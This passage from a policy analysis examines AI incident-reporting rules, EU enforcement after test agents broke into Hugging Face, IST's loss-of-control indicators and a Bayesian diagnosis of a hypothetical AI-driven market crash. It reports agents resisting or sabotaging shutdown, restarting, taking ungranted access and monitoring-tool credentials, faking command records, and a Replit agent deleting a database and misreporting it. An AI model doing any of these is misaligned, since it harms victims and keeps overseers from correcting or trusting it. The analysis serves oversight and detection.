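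Under these rules, a register of AI incidents could be almost empty during a severe jobs crisis. Governments would still see the mass layoffs in employment statistics.

### The EU's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Hugging Face break-in is the first serious test of the EU's rules. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, just after both companies' disclosures.

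Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, says the Commission found the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and requested detailed information about security, outside evaluations and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The date of the requests is unclear. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first formal requests, on very similar subjects, to 29 August, and says the Commission hasn't officially named the recipients. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says the Commission approached the two companies in October about the break-ins. There may have been two rounds of requests.

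It isn't clear that the Act applies to this case at all, a question Euronews raised in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on sale, but not testing in real-world conditions. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the rules don't apply during testing but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. Punto Informatico expects this broad interpretation to lead to legal disputes.

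Under the official's argument, a company would have no duties under the Act while deciding how securely to isolate a test, and would acquire them only once the isolation had failed. Bloomberg's unnamed sources describe a better argument, that the break-ins could show a failure to assess risk during internal research. That would give companies a reason to take precautions beforehand, but the exemption for research is still an obstacle.

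As of early December, the Commission had not found any breach. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, though several news reports call the matter an investigation. Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings to begin in December or January. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

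### Eight criteria and ten incidents

The confusion over Hugging Face is partly a drafting problem, since lawmakers wrote the definitions before anyone had tried them on many real cases. Gomez and colleagues tried to do this systematically. They took 27 features that other reporting rules use, from fields including public health, finance and nuclear safety, and reduced them to eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response:

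1. AI helped to cause the incident.
2. No existing exemption, such as one for military uses, applies.
3. The incident belongs to a short list that calls for immediate escalation: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, or loss of control by the developer.
4. It shares a root cause with earlier incidents, in which case assessors judge them together.
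5. It has caused a recognised kind of harm that reaches at least level 4 on a five-level scale.
6. Containing it requires several countries to cooperate.
7. It has done permanent damage in one country that affects others.
8. It was a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere.

Assessors work through the criteria in order and reach one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means that no international response is necessary. Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents.

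| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | State-sponsored espionage using Claude; sexualised deepfakes from the chatbot Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence; Russian disinformation planted in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
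| Discard (3) | An alleged ricin plot in India, where nobody confirmed that AI was involved; Israeli military targeting systems; OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The framework assigned a stronger response to the espionage, which people directed, than to the coding agent, which seems to have chosen its target itself. This result fits the framework's design. Gomez and colleagues left out intent because responders can rarely establish it in the first hours, and because the World Health Organization's rules apply to an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate. They left out autonomy because the trigger for loss of control covers the cases that matter. They also rejected a separate threshold for economic impact, which they count as one kind of harm among several.

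These choices are sensible for a first response. But "escalate" doesn't distinguish misuse from loss of control, so somebody still has to determine afterwards which one occurred.

The results for the deepfakes and the psychological harm are less convincing than they look in the table. Gomez and colleagues say both cases escalated because their combined severity was high enough. But they also say that neither case reached level 4 in any single category of harm when they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, and that the framework has no way to add up several level 3 harms. If the scale is applied strictly, neither case should have escalated. The assessors' judgement that these harms were severe seems right, but the escalations depended on that judgement rather than on the written criteria.

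Ten incidents are also too few to estimate how often the criteria would fail, and the framework's designers chose the cases themselves. The exercise is more useful for finding faults in rules than for proving that these eight criteria work.

### How rules miss serious cases

Gomez and colleagues identify four patterns that cause rules to miss incidents. The first is waiting for confirmed harm when the danger comes earlier. If a thief copies a model's weights, the developer can see the theft but may never learn what the thief does with them. A rule that requires an injury depends on facts the developer may not have.

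Rules also tend to judge incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 sexualised images of people every hour without their consent. A single image might rate only level 2 or 3 for severity, and none would trigger an international response on its own. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers computer failures in finance, avoids this problem by making firms add together incidents that share a root cause.

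Another problem is legal wording that nobody can test. Before an engineer could detect a breach of "obligations intended to protect fundamental rights" in a company's data, someone would have to list every such obligation and define what counts as a breach of each. Precise numbers avoid this problem but leave gaps, since a cyberattack that harms 10,000 people can still fall below a $1 billion threshold. DORA uses lower numbers that firms can measure during an incident, such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or €100,000 of losses.

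The last pattern is that every rule is built around separate events. Some harms have no clear beginning or end, and Gomez and colleagues call these standing conditions. For example, OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or some 500,000 people, show signs of possible psychosis or mania. Requiring a report whenever such harm exists would trigger the rule permanently, but if the rule required a distinct event, it might never be triggered.

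### Tolerances for continuing harm

Banks face a similar problem with fraud. It never stops, so they respond when total losses exceed a set tolerance rather than treating each stolen card as a crisis. Gomez and colleagues propose the same approach for standing conditions. Companies and regulators would first agree on categories of harm, then measure those harms continuously, and only then set the levels that trigger a response.

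The order matters because figures from different companies aren't yet comparable. OpenAI counts users who show signs of a mental health crisis, while Anthropic's researchers rate conversations for disempowerment potential. These measures overlap, but nobody can add them together, and without a common definition each company chooses its own baseline.

Tolerance-based monitoring seems to suit economic disruption better than it suits chatbot harms. Governments agreed decades ago on how to define unemployment, and they already measure it every month.

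Suppose 10,000 office workers in a region claim unemployment benefit in a normal month, and the government sets a tolerance of 12,000. One hundred firms then adopt AI agents, and each dismisses 25 people in the same month. An incident rule that applied to dismissals of 50 or more people by a single firm would produce no reports, even though claims would rise to 12,500, above the tolerance.

Incident reports would be a poor tool here even with a lower threshold. A firm that lawfully replaces staff has done nothing wrong, and it may not know whether the main reason was AI, weak sales or high interest rates. A tolerance doesn't require anyone to report the cause. But an ordinary recession would also trigger it, so a government would need a second measure, such as firms' use of AI in the affected occupations, before concluding that AI was responsible.

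Active loss of control needs a different kind of rule, more like the WHO's rule for smallpox, which requires a report of even a single case anywhere. A bank can tolerate some fraud because each loss is small and it can absorb them all, but setting an acceptable number of escaped agents per year would make little sense if one of them could do irreversible damage.

Passive loss of control is closer to an ongoing condition than an incident. Banks don't lose the ability to make their own lending decisions on a particular day, so there is no event to report. A tolerance like the lending bank's five-day limit would suit this kind of loss better than incident reporting.

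### Reporting before or after harm

The first good reason to wait for harm before requiring a report is the number of false alarms. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 11.3 incidents a day, or about 4,100 a year. If a regulator spent two working days on each, it would need about 37 full-time staff (8,200 ÷ 220 working days). Nearly all of them would be reading about agents that did little or no damage, and they could easily miss important reports.

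The other is legal certainty. A company can usually establish whether someone died, but reasonable people will disagree about whether an agent's behaviour created a "reasonably foreseeable" risk. Vague duties are a particular problem when a company can be fined for misreading them. Small developers might also report everything to be safe, or stop running realistic tests.

Earlier triggers could help because a report made after serious harm may come too late. Gomez and colleagues think early reporting is justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Theft of a powerful model's weights meets all three conditions, while a chatbot ignoring an instruction about its tone meets none. Limiting early reports to a narrow list of incidents that meet these conditions could therefore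 avoid most false alarms.

Developers are also best placed to see early warnings but have the least incentive to report them. National Law Review expects the American definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits, and to become a standard for judging whether a company acted reasonably. That might encourage better security, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid the words "control incident" in a voluntary report. Aviation deals with this problem by investigating near misses without assigning blame. Regulators could offer AI companies similar protection when they promptly report incidents that turn out to be minor.

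Early triggers could be as precise as harm thresholds. A rule could require a report whenever an agent in a test reaches an outside network that its operator hasn't approved, or gains administrator access it wasn't given. Companies can check for both in their logs, without working out what the agent was trying to do or what might have happened next.

Under such a rule, OpenAI's reporting period would have begun around 26 May, when a team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. With a deadline of 72 hours, a regulator would have received a report by about 29 May, six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. It is uncertain whether that would have prevented anything. OpenAI's staff had the same information and didn't recognise its importance, and a regulator with thousands of other reports to read might not have done better.

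## Combining the indicators in a worked diagnosis

An early report of an agent breaking its limits helps only if its readers can tell how serious it is. Intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the Cold War, when a rival's troop movements could mean either an exercise or an invasion. American agencies developed a method called indications and warning, in which analysts decide in advance what to watch for and how to respond if they see it. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) adapted the method to loss of control.

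### Seven indicators and a scale from 0 to 5

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish an indicator, a behaviour that could signal progress towards loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, resisting shutdown is an indicator, and a Palisade Research experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs is an indication of it.

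The framework has seven indicators. The last column below gives an example of how a person could cause the same signs, and is not part of the framework.

| Indicator | Signs to look for | How misuse could produce them |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming (secretly pursuing another aim while seeming to obey) | Missing or inconsistent reasoning, invented explanations | An attacker tells an agent to hide what it is doing |
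| Manipulation | Different behaviour towards vulnerable people | A fraudster tells a chatbot to find easy victims |
| Deception | Answers that differ between tests and real use | A company tells its chatbot to mislead customers |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown, returning to old behaviour after a safety update | An attacker programs agents to restart |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission | A thief uses an agent to steal data |
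| Goal misgeneralisation | Good results in training, but harmful methods or failures in new situations | Someone plants misleading examples in the training data |
| Drift (gradual loss of safe behaviour) | Unrecorded changes to the model | An employee secretly alters the model |

The indications then determine a warning level:

| Level | What puts us there |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
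| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent incidents across different deployments, two or more indicators in the same system, and/or incidents that become more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents in deployed systems, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside their limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
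| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fail, corrections don't work and harm is widespread; and/or a system has pursued its own aims, with effects spreading through critical infrastructure |

The level rises as the behaviour spreads from laboratories to products, more indicators occur together, and concealment and harm appear. Only level 5 depends mainly on whether people can still correct the system, so only that level resembles the working definition of loss of control.

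The dollar scale in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025) grades events by harm. IST's scale depends more on behaviour, so a small escape can raise the level even if it causes almost no harm. That makes it much better for early warning, but a single number still combines very different problems. Level 3 could mean many minor incidents or one system that both lies and resists shutdown.

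### Whether the indicators exclude misuse

The definitions mostly concern what an AI system does by itself. Unauthorised resource acquisition, for example, means "autonomous efforts" to obtain resources. But the signs don't show whether the effort was autonomous. An unexpected network connection looks the same whether an agent opened it unprompted or on a thief's instructions. The framework has no separate step for ruling out misuse.

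It also includes some ordinary malfunctions. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as goal misgeneralisation, citing an analysis of more than 7,700 AI-generated files that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of the code. Human programmers also write insecure code, and the figure doesn't show that the models were competently pursuing another aim.

The executive summary and full table of the framework by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues differ on whether level 4 requires harm. The summary lists widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, concealment and measurable harm, as if all four were necessary. The table adds "and/or", followed by an alternative for systems that can operate outside their limits and undermine safety mechanisms, so a system could reach level 4 without harming anyone.

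It is also unclear whether any one of the four conditions in the summary would be enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that the Replit agent that deleted a production database in 2025 also created over 4,000 fake user records and falsely said the deletion could not be reversed. They identify deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case, so it had three indicators as well as concealment and measurable harm. If one condition were enough, this quickly contained incident would have put the world at "severe" before IST published the scale. The sensible reading is that all four conditions must hold unless the case qualifies by the other route.

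### Where the 2026 incidents would place us

On that reading, the incidents of 2026 put us at level 3 at least. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face gained access nobody had given them and faked records of their commands, and models from Anthropic and Google also broke into real organisations, which looks like a consistent pattern across developers. However, the scale has no rule for an incident that begins in a test and ends on another company's computers. Level 1 no longer fits, because it covers behaviour seen only in research or controlled tests, but the break-ins weren't failures of products in ordinary use either.

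Level 4 arguably fits by the route that doesn't require harm. When agents later took over one of OpenAI's research clusters, they also obtained credentials for the security monitoring tool, according to The New Indian Express' *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*. Level 5 doesn't fit, because OpenAI's shutdown worked.

In The Tribune's *OpenAI agents not proof AI is 'out of control', need stronger guardrails*, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, argues that people should stop citing these agents as proof that AI is out of control. She says people set the wrong boundaries and rewards, and the models did "exactly what we trained them to do". She is probably right about much of the cause, since OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded unauthorised access during training. But a badly chosen reward is one of the main ways a system could come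 to pursue an aim nobody approved, so her explanation isn't a reason to lower the warning level.

IST took no formal position on the current level in February, although its evidence already ruled out levels 0 and 1. It doesn't seem to have announced a position since. If detection lags behind what AI can do, as Verma argued in IST's December post, a low reading on the scale could mean that people had missed the incidents.

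### No agreed threshold for an emergency

In their July 2025 study for RAND, Somani and colleagues noted that there was no threshold for an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also had no consistent approach to escalating a risk, and there was no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

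There still seem to be no agreed thresholds for escalation. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* lists setting them in advance among participants' priorities for crisis preparation. China issued an emergency-response guide in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), but it is for generative AI services, and the most serious incidents of 2026 began in developers' internal tests. The American guidance of October 2026 leaves severity scores for later.

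IST's levels can't fill this gap alone, because they mostly describe how worrying the general situation is. The scale is partly modeled on Britain's terrorism threat level, which police don't use to decide whether to evacuate a building.

Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* proposes a threshold for a single operation: control has failed when the people responsible can't prevent, interrupt or contain an AI system's unauthorised actions within the time the mission requires. In its hypothetical example, an operator suspends a military logistics system and sees a confirmation on the screen, but one of the system's agents keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

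This is a good test for deciding when to act because nobody has to prove what the agent intended. It also suits quickly contained cases. In July, after AISI detected unusual data transfers from its test runs, it ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. But a thief's agents could fail this diagnostic test just as an escaped system's could, so officials still need a way to determine the cause.

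### A market crash with three possible causes

Stuart Russell, quoted in the Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, thinks loss-of-control events "could easily occur in financial markets". Suppose AI trading agents at several firms start selling at the same time, and the market falls 9%, about as far as in the 2010 flash crash. Investigators begin with three explanations:

- **Obedient systems (90%):** The agents are following their firms' instructions, or have an ordinary fault.
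- **Misuse (9%):** Someone has directed the agents to cause a crash, perhaps after hacking the firms.
- **Loss of control (1%):** The agents have coordinated by themselves and are undermining attempts to stop them.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, and nobody has enough real cases to estimate them. The calculation also assumes that the observations are independent given each explanation, so that if misuse is the cause, for instance, finding one sign of it doesn't make the others more or less likely.

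For each observation, investigators multiply the probability of each explanation by how probable the observation would be if that explanation were true. They then divide each result by the total so the probabilities add up to 100%. A 9% fall is equally probable under all three explanations, so it leaves their probabilities unchanged.

Next, investigators discover that the agents used credentials nobody had granted them. The probability of this is 0.01 if the systems are obedient, 0.5 if they are being misused and 0.6 if control has been lost. Multiplying the previous probability of each explanation by these figures gives 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.009, 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 and 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, which add up to 0.06. Dividing each product by 0.06 gives updated probabilities of 15% for obedient systems, 75% for misuse and 10% for loss of control.

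The firms then shut the agents down, but the agents restart. Finally, investigators obtain logs of everything the agents read and find no instruction from an outsider or a rogue employee.

| Observation | Its probability under obedient systems / misuse / loss of control | Updated probabilities of obedient systems / misuse / loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| The market falls 9% | Equal | 90% / 9% / 1% |
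| The agents use credentials nobody granted | 0.01 / 0.5 / 0.6 | 15% / 75% / 10% |
| The agents restart after shutdown | 0.01 / 0.2 / 0.5 | 1% / 74% / 25% |
| Complete logs contain no outside instruction | 0.95 / 0.05 / 0.9 | 3% / 14% / 83% |

Misuse is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out, because a thief can tell agents to do almost anything they might do by themselves. The credentials and the restarts nearly rule out obedient systems, but they do little to separate loss of control from misuse. The likelihood ratios for loss of control over misuse are only 1.2 for the credentials (0.6 ÷ 0.5) and 2.5 for the restarts (0.5 ÷ 0.2), compared with 18 for the logs (0.9 ÷ 0.05).

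The diagnosis therefore depends on the logs. If they had been incomplete or had contained an outside instruction, the probability of misuse would have risen to about 97%, and the probability of loss of control would have fallen to about 3%. But clean logs would have been misleading on their own. If investigators had looked at them first, the probability that the systems were obedient would have risen from 90% to 98%, because agents that are doing their jobs properly also leave clean logs.

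IST's framework could have triggered the alarm too early. Once the agents restart, they show both unauthorised resource acquisition and self-preservation, and two indicators in the same system meet one of the conditions for level 3. But at that point, misuse is about three times as likely as loss of control.

The final 83% is only the probability that the agents are acting by themselves and undermining attempts to stop them. If the exchanges then block the agents' accounts and the selling stops for good, people have regained control, so the event doesn't meet the working definition of loss of control.

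### How much the result depends on one number

The 0.05 probability of clean logs under misuse is based on the assumption that attackers can rarely hide their instructions. A skilled attacker might hide them more often, for example by planting a hidden trigger during the model's training, before the logs begin. If the probability were 0.3, misuse and loss of control would each end at about 49%, and a fairly confident diagnosis would become an even split between the two.

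The result also depends on assuming that the indicators are independent. An attacker who has stolen credentials can use them to restart the agents, so investigators who have already found the credentials should be less surprised by the restarts. If that raised the probability of restarts under misuse from 0.2 to 0.5, the final probability of loss of control would be 69%.

Some uncertainty is easier to remove, such as whether ordinary software restarted the agents. Many firms use software that automatically restarts programs after they stop. If this made obedient agents 20% likely to restart, instead of 1%, the final probability that the systems are obedient would be 35%. The firms could check by switching off the restart software and shutting the agents down again.

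### False alarms and missed ones

Suppose the original numbers hold for 1,000 similar crashes, ten of which are losses of control. An alarm that goes off whenever agents use credentials nobody granted would sound 60 times, and six of those alarms would be real. Requiring restarts and clean logs as well would reduce the alarms to about three, most of them real. But it would miss about seven of the ten losses of control, because all three signs appear together in only 27% of them (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.9).

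Which alarm is better depends on the response. An action is worth taking if the probability of loss of control exceeds the action's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. Suppose an uncontained loss of control would cost $50 billion, and pausing the firms' agents for an hour would cost $50 million. The pause is worthwhile at any probability above 0.1%, so the firms should order it as soon as the market falls, when the probability is 1%. The pause might also stop a thief's agents, which strengthens the case for it.

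Suppose officials could suspend everybody's use of the same AI model for a week, at a cost of $25 billion. This would make little sense against a thief who controls only the trading agents, so officials should need a probability of loss of control above 50% to do it. The 83% in the original example is high enough, but if attackers can hide their instructions 30% of the time, the probability falls to 49%, just under the threshold.

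*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* recommends different responses depending on whether a system is deliberately undermining human control. For accidental cases, it favours automatic circuit-breakers that people can quickly reset. It would treat agents that drain the market of money before anyone can intervene as an accidental case, even if they were all obedient. For a system working against its operators, it recommends deliberate escalation and warns against lifting containment before removing the threat, because dormant copies may survive on other devices. Mistaking such a system for an accident could therefore do serious harm, since reopening the market would give it another chance to act against its operators.

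False alarms can also be disastrous, because the most drastic measures in that framework include shutting down power grids, which could cut off life-support equipment. The framework therefore recommends strengthening food, medicine and power supplies in advance, so that a shutdown does less harm and officials are more willing to order one when necessary. Similarly, if firms kept enough staff to work without the model, and this reduced the cost of the week-long suspension to $10 billion, the threshold would fall from 50% to 20%. Officials could then act when the agents restarted, without waiting for the logs.

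The loss from a missed alarm could also be far greater than $50 billion. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an AI takeover attempt would. The main differences were that the agents didn't aim to take over completely or see people as obstacles to overcome. These differences are very large but might not be visible early on. Officials who had learned to dismiss attacks like the one on Hugging Face could easily dismiss the start of a takeover attempt.

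Extreme losses make the simple formula hard to use. If a missed alarm would cost $50 trillion, the threshold for the week-long suspension would be 0.05%, and officials would have to order one after every such crash, even though 99% of the crashes had another cause. They would probably lose the authority to order a suspension long before they needed it. A cheap, automatic pause at the first sign of trouble avoids much of this problem if investigators can get the logs before the pause ends.

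### What each indicator separates

| Indicator | What it helps separate | How soon it appears | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job losses and unemployment | Economic disruption from ordinary conditions, but not from loss of control | Weeks to months, with later revisions | Governments and payroll companies |
| Share prices and bond yields | Expected upheaval from business as usual, but not its cause | Seconds | Public |
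| Scores for useful work | Rapid AI progress from slow progress | Often before release | Developers and outside testers |
| Crossing explicit limits in tests | Obedient from disobedient models | Before release, if testers have enough time | Developers and outside testers |
| Access nobody granted | Obedient systems from misuse or loss of control | Hours with good monitoring, months without it | Operators and victims |
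| Response to a stop command | Obedient systems from misuse or loss of control, and whether people can still stop them | Seconds to minutes | Operators and exchanges |
| Complete logs of instructions | Misuse from loss of control | Hours if investigators have access, otherwise weeks or never | Developers, operators and attackers |
| Computing with no accountable owner | Criminal or escaped systems from ordinary business | Days after someone checks | Cloud companies |
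| Time needed to return to human operation | Economic disruption from passive loss of control | Whenever an organisation tests it, possibly years before a crisis | The organisation itself |

Governments already have the employment figures, but they usually have to ask companies for the logs and the results of stop commands. Governments may also be getting less access before a crisis. The New Indian Express reports that AISI's time for testing models before release has shrunk from five weeks to five days. In the invented crash, investigators without the logs would put the probability of loss of control at 25% and of misuse at 74%. A regulator could make the logs available by requiring trading firms to store them with an exchange or another outside body, where neither the agents nor a thief could easily alter them.
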